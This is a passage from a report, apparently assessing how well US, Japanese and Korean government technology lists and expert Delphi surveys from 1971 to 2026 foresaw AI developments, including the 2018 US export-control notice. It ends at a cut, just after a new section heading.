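| Pentagon, May 1991 | "Machine intelligence and robotics" | Signal and image processing |
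| White House, March 1995 | "Artificial intelligence", under "intelligent complex adaptive systems" | Artificial intelligence |

Neural networks were therefore on an American government list 22 years before the ImageNet contest of 2012. But the compilers disagreed about what kind of technology they were, and each list included them only as one example among several. An official reading the Commerce list would have had no reason to connect them with the future of AI.

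The panel's omission of AI was at worst a small miss within its own horizon, which ended between 2001 and 2006. By then AI had produced dictation software and some other useful products, but nothing on the scale of what came after 2012.

### AI on the list of 1995

The White House's *National Critical Technologies Report* (1995), the third in the series, contains the last of the lists. It groups 27 areas into seven categories. AI appears three levels down, in the information and communication category, where it shares the area "intelligent complex adaptive systems" with autonomous robots.

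The White House's *Information and Communication*, the chapter on that category, defines AI much as the Pentagon had in 1991. It includes voice and image recognition, expert systems, game playing, and neural networks that learn from examples. It also notes that once people understand how a program does something clever, they tend to stop calling it AI and regard it as ordinary programming. This affects every list with an AI entry, because a forecaster who predicts success for "AI" may get no credit for successes that are later classified under another heading.

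The chapter's forecast about AI is mostly a ranking, which places it below other technologies for economic growth. The five areas with the highest potential for growth are components, computer systems, communications, information management, and software. Intelligent systems are in a second group with sensors, and the promise of this group was mainly for national security. The White House had in mind software that could search huge volumes of satellite photographs, and weapons that could recognise their targets. The ranking was about right for the next ten or fifteen years, because personal computers and the internet changed the economy far more than AI did, and it looks wrong only from the 2010s on.

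The comparison with other countries has held up less well. The White House relied on a 1993 study of expert systems and similar programs, which found that the United States led or tied with Japan in about as many areas as it trailed. Japan's advantages included its use of expert systems in consumer products and the number and quality of its projects in fuzzy logic, a technique that lets a statement be partly true, so that a washing machine can treat a load as "fairly dirty". Neither technique was important to the AI that emerged after 2012.

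### The Academy's criticism

The National Academy of Engineering reviewed the first wave of these lists in 1991. Besides its complaints about fashion and breadth, it objected that most of the compilers had done little or no original research. They had drawn up criteria, applied them and published the results without explaining their method. One criterion was whether a technology could cause "revolutionary" improvements in existing products. The Academy pointed out that companies whose fortunes depend on such predictions are often wrong, and it saw little reason to expect a committee to do better.

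GAO's interviews support this. The panel and the two departments needed to compare American technology with that of other countries, and the government had several systems for collecting such information. The people who made the lists told GAO they had not used any of these systems directly. They relied on briefings, intelligence sources and their own experts, in a process they called "very informal and unstructured". Panel members had found their own discussions especially valuable. The discussions may well have been valuable, but nobody who wasn't there could check the reasoning.

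The Academy also complained that the compilers said little about how much new money the technologies needed, who should provide it, what it would buy or by when. The Aerospace Industries Association went further by preparing a development plan, with a lead company in charge, for each technology on its own list, including AI. By 1991 it had finished the plans for rocket propulsion and composite materials, but not the one for AI.

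The Academy thought that exercises of this type have built-in shortcomings, not that the compilers had worked badly. A narrower list has risks too. A study for the Army reduced more than a hundred technologies to nine with the highest payoff by asking each group of specialists to nominate one or two. The nine include "battle management software technology", but neither AI in general nor neural networks.

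### The White House's reply

The best defence of the lists is that they were tools for coordination. In the introduction to the 1995 report, the White House says they were meant to identify where research should concentrate, stretch budgets that were no longer growing as fast, give agencies and Congress a common set of priorities, and show companies where they might cooperate. None of these purposes requires an accurate prediction of which technology will succeed. If a list helps two agencies discover that they are funding the same work, it is useful even if that work fails.

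There is some evidence of this kind of use. *Critical technologies research* describes a May 1992 workshop at which the Department of Energy brought together about 100 scientists, engineers and managers to discuss research in the panel's six broad areas. But a workshop is a modest result, and the 1995 list was poorly suited to setting priorities. A technology had to meet only one of the criteria in the White House's *Technology Selection and Analysis* (1995) to qualify. One was support for a major goal in the administration's research memorandum of May 1994, so a technology could be listed because it was already a priority.

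The budget figures show how little the list excluded. Federal agencies spent about $70 billion a year on research and development. The White House's *Activities Related to Critical Technologies* sets aside about $14 billion of basic research, with some exceptions, and about $26 billion of later military development, which the administration could not separate from the weapons programmes concerned. The document treats the remaining $30 billion or so as the core of the country's work on critical technologies. That is more or less all the applied research and early development the government paid for, so the Academy's complaint about breadth still applied four years later.

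Congress had tried to connect the list to the budget. A law of December 1991 required the president to write a multiyear research strategy for each critical technology he designated, starting from the panel's list, with budget estimates for the first five years. It also required an annual progress report from 1993, which had to include a copy of each strategy "if any". But the president decided which technologies to designate, and a president who designated none would have had no strategies to write. The requirement stayed in the Code after the panel's rules had lapsed.

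### What a place on the list did for AI funding

Congress also ordered reports on individual critical technologies. One of these, the Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, gives an unusually full account of AI in the early 1990s, with figures up to 1994. Total U.S. spending on AI research was a little over $200 million a year. The federal government paid about $150 million of this, including about $125 million from the Pentagon.

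Although AI was officially important, the department found that defence cuts had already reduced AI research and pushed what remained towards short-term projects. The cuts came even though one account that the department cites said DART, the transport-planning program from the Gulf War, had more than repaid everything the Pentagon's research agency had spent on AI in 30 years.

The department itself expected neural networks to grow quickly over the next decade and "perhaps overtake" expert systems. This was a bold prediction, since in 1993 companies selling neural networks had revenues of about $26 million, against $150 million for those selling expert systems. It was right about the direction, but the decisive breakthrough took almost two decades.

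The department's forecast about funding was less accurate than its forecast about the technology. It expected that companies would not come close to replacing the lost federal money, particularly for basic research. This was reasonable given that four publicly traded AI vendors had lost $106 million on revenues of $473 million over six years. But researchers at Google later developed the transformer, and OpenAI developed GPT-3.

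### RAND asks industry instead

The White House did not update the list after 1995. It commissioned a study from RAND, which ran a research centre that Congress had set up in 1990 as the Critical Technologies Institute. In July 1998 Congress renamed the centre the Science and Technology Policy Institute and removed the emphasis on critical technologies from its duties.

RAND interviewed managers from 39 companies in depth. *Critical Technologies* (Popper, 1998) explains that the administration thought private industry, which had advanced a great deal during the 1990s, was the true custodian of the country's technology. The managers most often named software, microelectronics and telecommunications, and sensors and imaging, but AI was not among their most frequent answers. New materials were becoming more important to them, and they saw manufacturing technology as a long-standing weakness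 that left American companies dependent on foreign equipment.

RAND asked the managers the question twice, first as representatives of their companies and then as technically informed citizens. As citizens, they mentioned energy, the environment and the life sciences much more often. The same people gave different lists because the question had a different purpose. This is probably the clearest evidence from the period that whether a technology is "critical" depends on the purpose for which it is being judged.

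SSTI, an American organisation that follows regional technology policy, noted in its summary of the study that the categories of critical technologies had not changed since 1991. This is weak evidence that the first panel had chosen well, because categories as broad as "software" and "materials" would have survived almost any seven years of technical change. Asking established companies also biases the results towards existing technology, because their managers know best what they already use.

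The managers wanted the government to pay for basic and high-risk research, to keep regulation favourable to business, and to bring companies together for early discussions of standards. Popper concluded that a review of critical technologies is more useful as a continuing conversation between government and industry than as a document, but that practical difficulties had so far prevented anyone from keeping such a conversation going.

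### The Militarily Critical Technologies List

Another Pentagon list, the Militarily Critical Technologies List, had a much more specific purpose, which was to guide export controls. The Export Administration Act of 1979 required the Pentagon to identify technologies that would significantly improve another country's military systems if American companies exported them. The Commerce Department was supposed to add these to its own control list, which determines what needs an export licence. The Pentagon published its first list in 1980.

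The list eventually had 20 sections and more than 500 datasheets. Each datasheet describes a technology and gives the values, such as a speed or an accuracy, at which it becomes militarily critical. No section is devoted to AI, and the closest is probably information systems, which has 25 datasheets.

GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006) reports that updates to the list received little review. Volunteers from government, industry and universities drafted them, and 20 Pentagon offices were supposed to review them. Of the 19 offices that GAO interviewed, eight said they lacked the expertise to judge whether the list was complete or accurate, and five received the updates but never commented. If an office did not reply within 30 days, the programme's managers assumed that it agreed. They told GAO that they took the scarcity of comments as a sign that the process was working well.

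The goal was to update every section at least once every four years, but nine of the 20 had not changed since 1996. Such delays matter because the list depends on numerical thresholds. If the speed of ordinary computer chips doubles every two years, a threshold left unrevised for ten years is too low by a factor of 32 and will cover chips that anyone can buy. The head of the electronics group acknowledged that some microprocessors were still listed as critical at levels that Commerce no longer controlled.

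Export officials at Commerce and the Pentagon told GAO that they did not use the list because it was too broad and out of date. Commerce, the State Department and companies had complained as early as 1982 that it was not specific enough for daily decisions. In 1996, the year of the last complete update, the Air Force told its staff not to use the list for export decisions and said they could consult it only as a kind of dictionary.

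The Pentagon then tried to repair the list. It doubled the budget to $4 million, set a new goal of updating each section every two years, and issued an instruction in 2008 directing its export-control office to consult the list. It updated fifteen sections in 2009. But according to GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013), the Pentagon later cut the budget to about $1.5 million, stopped the updates in 2011 and took the public version off the internet. The smaller budget came to less than $6,000 for each of the more than 500 datasheets to be revised every two years.

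The export-control office still did not consult the list, despite the instruction. It had 50 engineers and an informal network of specialists in the armed services and industry, who could give it newer information than any publication. Officials at Commerce and State, whom the list was meant to serve, told GAO that the end of the updates had not hindered their work. This is better evidence than their earlier complaints because it shows what happened once the list was out of date.

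Other people did miss the list. The Defense Security Service, which tracked foreign attempts to steal American technology, used the list's categories to sort them, and broad descriptions suited that purpose. Weapons programmes used the list to decide which components needed protection against an enemy who might capture and copy them. At least one research centre consulted it before releasing scientific results. Most of these users needed common terms more than a judgement about a particular chip or laser.

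Commerce officials also thought that a list precise enough for export decisions might have to be partly secret, because an adversary could learn what to look for from exact thresholds in a public document. Secrecy would have made the list harder to share with the companies and researchers who had to follow it.

### From a list to a decision

Congress and the Pentagon each tried to require that the lists be used. A 1991 law directed the president to turn the national list into strategies and budgets, but it left him a way to avoid doing so. A 2008 Pentagon instruction directed export officials to consult the military list, but they did not follow it. Requiring the use of a list seems to achieve little if the people making the decisions have better information or no money to spend.

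However, an official from the list's programme pointed out to GAO that informal expert advice leaves no record for later analysis and does not ensure that the same criteria apply each time. Without a record, there is no way to find out whether the engineers in the export-control office were good forecasters.

The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to either keep the list going or decide what should replace it. GAO later marked the recommendation as done, based on classified information. The Pentagon also began a new list of critical programmes and technologies. GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies* recommended that the Pentagon decide how to formally communicate the new list to the offices and agencies that needed it.

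This neglect makes the American lists of the 1990s easier to judge as forecasts, because they probably did little to bring about or prevent what they predicted for AI. Three of them mentioned neural networks in 1990 and 1991, but those mentions did not set off the events of 2012. They are therefore better evidence of foresight than they would be if the government had acted on them.

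## Japan's expert surveys since 1971

The compilers of the American lists left little record of their reasoning, but Japan has kept a much better one. About every five years since 1971, its government has asked large groups of experts when particular technologies will arrive, published their answers, and later had other experts judge whether the technologies had arrived. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a research institute of the science ministry, has run these surveys since the fifth, in 1992. It published the twelfth survey's forecasts in May 2025.

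The government borrowed the method from the United States when Japan was still catching up with other industrial countries. According to Cuhls's *Shaping the Future* (2016), the government thought Japan lacked a strategic view of science and technology, and it wanted companies and ministries to agree on one. Most other countries lost interest in such forecasts in the 1970s because their forecasters had not foreseen the oil crisis. Japanese officials instead concluded that an unpredictable future was a reason to update the forecasts regularly.

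### From a draft topic to a forecast year

The survey begins with panels of specialists drafting "topics", which are short descriptions of future developments. A topic normally ends with one of four stages: explanation by researchers, development, practical use, or widespread use. Decades can separate development from widespread use, so the choice of stage greatly affects the forecast.

For the eleventh survey, published in 2019, NISTEP had a steering committee of 11 people and seven panels with 74 members in total. They started from the topics of the previous survey. They also searched the minutes of government councils, press releases and descriptions of publicly funded research, looked through 895 active research areas, and held workshops with learned societies. They ended up with 702 topics.

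NISTEP then sends out the questionnaire. Experts choose which topics to answer, rate the importance of each, and name the year they expect it to happen. In the second round, first-round respondents see a summary of everyone's answers and can change their own. NISTEP's *Preliminary Results of the Delphi Survey* (2019) reports 6,697 respondents in the first round and 5,352 in the second.

The published forecast is the median, the middle answer when all the answers are in order. Suppose nine experts name the years 2028, 2030, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2038, 2040, 2045 and 2060. The forecast is 2035, and the middle half of the answers runs from 2030 to 2040. If the expert who named 2060 sees this summary and switches to 2045, the full range narrows but the forecast stays the same.

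The second round usually changes the forecasts less than one might expect. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that the median year moved in about 20% of topics in the tenth survey, typically two or three years later. The range of answers narrowed in about half of topics, to around five years. This narrowing can be misleading, because the experts have seen one another's opinions but no new evidence about the technology.

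A median also hides any expert who disagrees with the rest and turns out to be right. In the example above, the forecast would still be 2035 if the most optimistic expert had named 2026 because of a breakthrough unknown to the others. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes a real case. In the sixth survey, experts expected livestock to be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015. Soon after they had answered, in February 1997, Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, 18 years ahead of the forecast. The first survey's 1971 forecast for a similar technique in laboratory animals was much closer, at 2000.

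In more recent surveys, experts estimate two dates: when the technology will exist and when society will use it. The ninth survey, for example, forecast cheap and efficient thin-film solar cells for 2019 and their general use for 2027. The Pentagon's 1991 milestones each had only one date.

The twelfth survey followed the same steps. NISTEP (2024) lists 836 topics in eight fields, with a horizon of 2055. The first round ran from 20 June to 31 July 2024, and the second followed in August and September.

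### What happened to the first five surveys

NISTEP has checked old forecasts since 1992. The broadest of the early checks accompanied the ninth survey. In late 2009, twelve panels of experts sorted the topics of the first five surveys into "fully realized", "partially realized" and "not realized". Yokoo reports that about 70% had been fully or partially realized.

That figure hides a large change. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* compares the five surveys slightly less than 20 years after each appeared. The table combines the study's percentages with topic counts from Yokoo.

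| Survey | Topics | Year of judgement | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of topics realised fully or partly was slightly higher for the fifth survey than for the first, 68% against 64%, but the share fully realised had fallen by almost two thirds. About 18% of all the forecasts had fully come true at this age. Counting a partly realised topic as half a success, the first survey scores 46 out of 100 and the fifth 39.

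Harder questions explain the results better than a decline in the Japanese experts' forecasting ability does. The Institute for Future Engineering sorted the topics by how soon the experts had expected them, and short-term topics made up 24% of the first survey but less than 2% of the fifth. The surveys cover the next 30 years, so many of the fifth survey's topics were not yet due when the panels judged them in 2009. The later surveys also contained more topics about widespread use, which depends on prices, laws and habits as well as on technology. Panels often marked these topics as partly realised.

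### What "partly realised" means

A panel could choose "partially realized" if part of a topic had come true, or if the topic had come true from some points of view but not others. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) distinguishes three cases: a topic with several parts, some of which have happened; an unclearly defined topic that has happened to some degree; and a topic that has happened in some places or respects but not in all.

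The first and third cases are reasonable. For example, one topic in the fifth survey forecasts better methods of checking software, which would allow people to write large programs quickly and without errors. If programmers became much faster but still made mistakes, "partly realised" would be a fair verdict. The second case is more worrying because a Japanese panel could count vague predictions as partial successes, whereas Funk left them out of the score.

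Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the fifth survey that the panels thought had happened more than five years ahead of schedule, but all of them were only partly realised. One was space tourism, which experts had forecast for 2016. By 2009 a few very rich people had paid to visit the International Space Station, but ordinary tourists could not go.

The list also forecasts "artificial intelligence technology that mimicks the thought process in the brain" for 2017. The panel marked this topic as partly realised in 2009, three years before a deep learning system won the ImageNet contest, and the official record treats the forecast as a success that came eight years early. By 2009 computers could beat the world chess champion and transcribe speech reasonably well, but not in a way that much resembled human thought. A strict panel might call the topic unrealised even today, because nobody has shown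 that language models think as brains do.

The panels may not have applied the same standard from one check to the next. Cuhls gives combined rates of 69%, 68%, 73% and 66% for the first four surveys, but the table above gives 84% for the second. That gap of 16 percentage points is larger than most of the differences between surveys. Technologies rarely disappear once they exist, so the most likely explanation is that two groups of experts interpreted the same topics differently.

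The 2009 check also did not measure how far the forecast years were from the actual ones. Yokoo rightly explains that it is often difficult to name the year in which something happened, but this means that the dates in the world's largest collection of dated technology forecasts have mostly gone untested. As a rough indication, Yokoo reports that between 20% and 30% of the topics that experts had expected to come true after the date of the check had already done so, at least in part. This was the case for 29 of the 46 life science topics that the fifth survey had placed after 2010, but for only one or two in energy and in space.

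### Information technology and the later surveys

A high proportion of the information technology forecasts had been fully realised by the 2009 check. The experts had foreseen much of what people now do on the internet, without using the word "internet". In the first survey, they forecast a worldwide system for booking travel and hotels by 1980 and direct access to foreign databases by 1987. In the fifth, they forecast that by 2005 people would commonly search and watch films and television programmes from an electronic library, and YouTube opened that year.

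Failed forecasts in this field were often wrong because another technology had done the job. Panels gave this reason more often for information technology and electronics than for other fields, and in the fourth and fifth surveys it accounted for about 30% of unrealised topics. For example, experts expected a digital telephone network called ISDN to connect almost every country by 2004, but the internet made it unnecessary. They also expected people to subscribe to electronic newspapers through scrambled television signals. As with the Pentagon's goals, the forecasts were more accurate about what technology would be able to do than about how it would do it.

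While preparing the twelfth survey, NISTEP commissioned the Institute for Future Engineering to do another check of how topics from past surveys stood after 20 years. It published the results in August 2023 in Kurogi and Yokoo's *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T* (2023). The check covered 1,596 topics, of which 1,065 came from the seventh survey of 2001, 384 had appeared only in the sixth, and 147 were topics from the fifth that the panels of 2009 had marked as unrealised. Again, about 70% of the topics had been realised at least in part.

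The procedure was stricter than before. Researchers first looked for press releases and news reports as evidence for each topic. They then put the uncertain cases to NISTEP's network of experts, and specialists with forecasting experience made the final decision. Almost a tenth of the sample were earlier failures, which put the forecasters at somewhat of a disadvantage. The repeated figure of 70% is therefore a little more impressive than it looks, although it still depends on the same generous category.

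Cuhls objects to this way of scoring. A government may read a forecast, decide that it does not want the technology, and stop funding it. The topic then counts as a failure even though the survey informed the decision. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. In 1972, Japanese ministries relied on the survey's results when they gave companies a clear signal to back the fax machine, so its later success was partly the result of the forecast. Both points are valid, but they probably affect only a small share of several thousand topics, and they do not justify counting a half-fulfilled forecast as a success.

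### AI disappears and returns

Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *Trends in Science and Technology Forecasts on Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence*, searched the topics of all twelve surveys for "AI" and its Japanese equivalent. They found 122 matching topics among roughly 10,000, none of them from the first three surveys.

| Survey | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
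|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI topics | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

The 2010 survey contained no topic about AI, two years before the ImageNet contest. In 2025, AI appeared in 44 of the 836 topics, about 5%.

Kishimoto and Tomizawa connect the two peaks with two periods of general enthusiasm for AI, beginning in about 1980 and 2010. Panels draft their topics a few years before a survey appears, so the topics in the 1987 survey date from the early 1980s, when Japan was starting its "fifth generation" project to build computers that reasoned with rules. The number of topics rose after the enthusiasm began and fell after it faded, which fits the National Academy of Engineering's suspicion that expert consensus follows fashion.

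Two things weaken the evidence somewhat. Researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" when it was unpopular, so some topics from 2005 and 2010 may concern AI under another name. The search also misses topics about particular abilities. NISTEP's *Survey Results for ICT and Analytics*, from the tenth survey in 2015, has one heading for AI and a separate one for vision and language processing. None of the 122 topics in Kishimoto and Tomizawa's summary is about translation, and it seems unlikely that Japanese experts never considered it. None is about chess or Go either, although the tenth survey included an AI that could referee sports. A year after that survey, a Google DeepMind program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players.

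### The uses of ChatGPT, in 1987

Some topics from before 2000 are surprisingly good descriptions of what people now do with language models. The 1987 survey included a workstation that would do a secretary's work, a teaching program with the knowledge of an experienced teacher, and an AI that would advise families at home. The 1992 survey added an AI that would suggest ideas in conversation with its user.

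However, the experts did not consider these things important. They gave the secretary 61 out of 100, the teacher 51 and the family adviser 30. The conversational source of ideas received 49 in 1992 and 46 in 1997. Their highest ratings went to robots for work in space (90) and an AI that would help aircraft take off and land safely (89). An official who allocated money by the 1987 ratings would have put the family adviser last.

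Ratings also fell as enthusiasm faded. An "AI chip" that understands emotions scored 64 in 1997, 59 in 2001 and 49 in 2005, when it was the only AI topic left. Language topics returned in the tenth survey, which included an AI that understands and takes part in a conversation (rated 72) and another that teaches foreign languages (63).

The lead time to the release of ChatGPT is 35 years counting from the secretarial workstation, or seven years counting from the conversation topic of 2015. The longer figure gives the experts too much credit, because a forecast that disappears from the surveys for a decade before it comes true is little help to anyone who reads the latest edition.

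Forecast years are more informative than lead times. In one of the clearest examples for language, from Yokoo, experts in 1977 expected people to be able to program computers by voice in 1996. The 2009 panels marked this as unrealised and gave "low needs" as the reason. From about 2023, people could describe a program aloud to a language model and get working code, so the forecast was roughly 27 years too early. The panels' explanation also looks doubtful now, because although people had shown little interest in dictating code word by word, demand for programs that understand a spoken request turned out to be very large.

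Together with the topics from 1987, this forecast suggests that Japanese experts imagined the uses of language abilities early, underestimated the difficulty, and then lost interest before the methods that worked had appeared, though a single forecast cannot show whether they generally expected these abilities too soon. The Pentagon made a similar mistake when it expected databases to be filled automatically from messages by 2000.

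Some early topics have come to nothing. Four surveys in a row, from 1987 to 2001, included a "hybrid" AI that would join computer chips to living cells. The medical topics since 2015 are much more practical, such as diagnosing patients, transporting injured people and designing drugs.

The twelfth survey has the opposite problem, since some of its topics were hardly forecasts any more. One describes a personal AI that serves as doctor, tutor, trainer and secretary. When experts answered the survey in summer 2024, well over 100 million people were already using ChatGPT every week, many of them for these purposes. Other topics are further off, including a general AI at least as good as human experts (79), an AI that forms and tests hypotheses (72), and preparations for an AI that surpasses humanity (78).

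The importance ratings for other subjects suggest some caution about these high scores. Koiwai (2026), in *Coexistence by Blending and Crossing Boundaries*, compares the latest ratings, on a scale from 0 to 2, with earlier ones. A portable sensor for infectious diseases scored 1.00 in 2019 and 1.44 when NISTEP asked again in 2021, during the pandemic, which placed it sixth among all topics. In the twelfth survey, the top five were recycling in battery production, three topics about floods and weather, and protection against hackers. Only the last of these had been in the top ten in 2021. Some of the change comes from new topics, but experts clearly give weight to recent events. The release of ChatGPT probably raised the ratings for AI in the same way.

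### Transport

Yokoo and Cuhls both rank transport, together with energy, near the bottom for realisation. One example is the forecast of a traffic control system that would keep cars moving smoothly through a large city. In 1971 experts expected it in 1983. Later surveys moved the date to 1996, 1997 and 1998, and finally the 1992 survey moved it to 2003, 20 years after the original date. The 2009 panels accepted the 1982 version as partly realised and rejected the others.

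The wording changed a little each time, and the later surveys shifted from directing traffic to managing demand for road space, so the forecasters were not simply repeating themselves. But anyone who looked back in 1982 at the first three dates would have had good reason to distrust the next one. NISTEP could have shown experts this history along with the summary of their colleagues' answers, which might well have improved accuracy more than a second round of opinions.

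The AI topics in this field cover aircraft, ships and submarines. Eight of the nine date from 1987 to 2001, and they include systems for preventing collisions at sea and docking ships automatically. Self-driving cars appear in the eleventh survey, but the keyword search misses them. The Engineering Academy of Japan (2022) reprints some of that survey's expected dates for adoption in society. Experts expected fully automated "level 5" driving, in which a car can drive itself wherever a human could, in 2034. They expected AI to control physical systems by 2030, and broad agreement on how humans and AI should relate to each other by 2035.

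None of these forecasts is due yet. The driving forecast is specific enough to be proved wrong, because level 5 excludes driverless taxis that work only in certain areas, such as Waymo's. If the topic had been just "autonomous vehicles", as in the Pentagon's plan, the forecast would already count as a success. The topic on social agreement is far vaguer, and a future panel will almost certainly mark it as partly realised.

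### South Korea's check

South Korea adopted the Delphi method in 1993 and has checked the forecasts in its first survey against outcomes. *Foresight for Science and Technology Priority Setting in Korea* (Choi and Choi, 2015) reports that of the 1,109 technologies experts had expected by 2010, 470 were fully in place, 331 were partly in place and 308 were not. The official accuracy rate of 72.2% counts the partial cases as correct, and without them the rate is 42.4%.

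The combined rate is almost the same as Japan's, but the share of full successes is much higher than the 28% in Japan's first survey. The main reason is probably that South Korea counted only technologies whose date had passed, whereas Japan counted every topic, including those due ten years later. Korean experts may also have been better forecasters or chosen easier topics. The Korean rule is fairer for judging accuracy, and Japan could apply it to its existing data.

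Partial success is also hard to judge in South Korea's forecasts. Choi and Choi explain that the verdict on these 331 technologies depended on the evaluator's point of view, because a technology either had several components or was described ambiguously. The reasons given for failed forecasts are also largely the same in both countries. Technical difficulty was the most common obstacle in South Korea, at 33%, followed by poor economic prospects at 16% and lack of research money at 12%.

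The Korean surveys have a more direct role in policy than the Japanese ones. A 2001 law requires the government to repeat them regularly, and their results go into a five-year plan that determines the country's strategic technologies. The later forecasts may therefore be partly self-fulfilling.

### From the surveys to the research plans

Japan also introduced five-year plans for science and technology after a 1995 law. Cuhls notes that the first plan doubled government spending on research. Since 2001 a council under the prime minister has drawn up the plans, and NISTEP times its surveys to fit their schedule. The eleventh survey came out shortly before the plan for 2021 to 2025, and the twelfth before the plan for 2026 to 2030.

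It is harder to say how much the surveys influence the plans. In *The 12th Science and Technology Foresight*, Kurogi (2025) makes the modest claim that they are basic material for discussions about the plan and other policies. In a paper for the latest plan, the Cabinet Office credits NISTEP and a think tank of the Japan Science and Technology Agency with helping the state identify important fields of technology. Cuhls, however, reports that an evaluation around 2015 included the criticism that policymakers did not know about the surveys at all. Some doubted that Japan still needed such surveys when so much information was available online.

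NISTEP has responded by adding other methods. The twelfth survey had four parts: a search for early signs of change, discussions with young people and other citizens about the future they want, the Delphi questionnaire, and scenarios for 2050. AI is prominent in NISTEP's March 2026 general report. As Koiwai describes it, the report treats AI and robots as partners with whom people will live. It also recommends that designers deliberately leave some tasks unautomated so that people keep their curiosity and creativity. Later panels will not be able to mark these statements as true or false, because they are about what Japan should want.

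### The economic-security list of 2022

Japan's critical-technology list in the strict sense is much newer than the surveys. The Economic Security Promotion Act of May 2022 allows the government to support "specified critical technologies", which are advanced technologies that could harm the country's security if outsiders misused them or if Japan could not obtain what it needs to develop them. In September 2022 the cabinet adopted guidelines that list 20 fields in which to look for them. AI and machine learning share one entry. Robotics, quantum information science and brain-computer interfaces each have their own.

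A survey topic describes a particular development and has a year attached, but it does not automatically receive funding. The 20 fields on the government's list have no dates and are so broad that they can hardly turn out to be wrong, yet they come with a budget of about ¥500 billion, which the government set aside for research on critical technologies in what it calls the K Program.

Officials had to be more specific than the list before they could spend the money. The K Program's first research plan, from September 2022, includes methods of protecting AI systems against attack. The second, from August 2023, adds tools for analysing disinformation. Experts in the 2019 survey had rated a topic on preventing the spread of disinformation at 79 out of 100. The survey may have had some influence on this addition, but by 2023 ministers would have known about disinformation without it.

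## The American notice of 2018 and the export controls that followed

In 2018 Congress tried again to connect a list of technologies to export law, although export officials had seldom used the Pentagon's earlier list. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which became law on 13 August, authorises the Commerce Department to control exports of "emerging and foundational technologies", meaning those that are essential to national security and that the law does not already treat as critical.

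### What officials must weigh under section 1758

The Act leaves both kinds of technology undefined, as the law firm Covington's *Commerce Requests Comment on Criteria for Identifying Emerging Technologies* (2018) points out. It lays down a procedure instead. Officials from several departments choose the technologies together, using public and secret information, and they must consider:

- how far other countries have developed the technology
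- what effect controls would have on its development in the United States
- how well controls would limit its spread abroad

A control makes sense under the Act mainly when the United States has something that other countries cannot soon make. If laboratories in China and Europe already use a technique and have published it, an American licence requirement would do little to stop its spread and might drive away the foreign customers and staff on whom American companies depend.

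Once officials have chosen a technology, Commerce must require a licence at least for exports to countries under an American embargo, which includes China because arms embargoes count. Covington explains that anything Commerce controls as an emerging technology also automatically becomes a "critical technology" for the committee that screens foreign investment in American companies. A start-up could therefore need a licence to sell its product abroad and also have to declare a foreign investor to the government.

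### Eleven kinds of AI

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, published *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* on 19 November 2018. In it, the bureau listed 14 categories of technology and asked the public what to control within them. The first of its seven questions was how to define an emerging technology, so the bureau had published its categories before it had a definition. After people asked for more time to reply, the bureau moved the deadline from 19 December 2018 to 10 January 2019.

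Crowell & Moring's *Identifying and Defining Emerging Technologies Subject to Control* (2018) notes that the notice's categories largely match those in an earlier report on China, published the same year by DIUx, the Pentagon's office for working with Silicon Valley. The notice shows signs of haste. The four entries under brain-computer interfaces are nearly synonymous, and one of the robotics entries is "robot compliers", presumably a misprint for "compilers".

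AI has eleven entries, more than any other category. Four are methods, four are abilities, two are equipment that AI runs on, and one is a use that worried officials. The table scores each entry by whether it had become important by late 2026.

| Entry in the notice | What happened by late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks and deep learning | The basis of nearly all leading AI systems | 1 |
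| Evolution and genetic computation | A minor method, though Google DeepMind combined it with language models in 2025 to search for better algorithms | ½ |
| Reinforcement learning | Part of the training of ChatGPT and of later agents | 1 |
| Computer vision | In everyday use, from phones to driverless taxis | 1 |
| Expert systems | No significant role in leading AI systems | 0 |
| Speech and audio processing | In everyday use | 1 |
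| Natural language processing | The field of the large language models | 1 |
| Planning | Agents plan and carry out long tasks, mostly with language models | 1 |
| Audio and video manipulation | Cloned voices and faked videos are cheap and common | 1 |
| AI cloud technologies | Most companies rent the computers on which they run AI | 1 |
| AI chipsets | The main object of American export controls on AI | 1 |

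The total is 9.5 out of 11, a precision of 0.86, but six of the nine full successes needed no foresight. By 2018 deep learning had dominated image recognition for six years, and a program trained by reinforcement learning had beaten Lee Sedol at Go. Millions of people were already talking to their phones and using automatic translation.

The other three entries deserve more credit. The word "deepfake" was only about a year old when the bureau used it. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls imitating President Biden's voice. That is a good marker event for voice cloning, and it gives the entry a lead time of just over five years. The AI chip business already existed in 2018 but was small. Nvidia, the largest maker, had data-centre sales of about $3 billion in the fiscal year then ending and about $115 billion six years later. The market for renting such chips through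 the cloud grew as well.

Coverage was much worse. Of the five developments with marker events in this report's first table, the notice names deep learning and, in its entry on audio and video, part of generative AI. It omits transformers, foundation models and agents, so coverage is between 0.2 and 0.4. All three fall under "neural networks and deep learning", an entry so broad that it hardly counts as naming them.

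The bureau gave machine translation as its example of language processing, which was a fair choice in 2018 and a slightly lucky one, since Google's researchers had developed the transformer for translation the year before. But the notice treats language as one of four abilities, and nothing in it suggests that a program trained on text would soon write software, pass examinations and take over many of the tasks covered by the neighbouring entries.

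Expert systems are the strangest entry, because their heyday was in the 1980s and they were hardly "emerging" in 2018. The list also includes genetic algorithms, and the two together make it resemble the table of contents of an AI textbook. The compilers probably wanted to leave nothing out, since an extra entry does no harm in a request for comments.

### A control on one kind of image software

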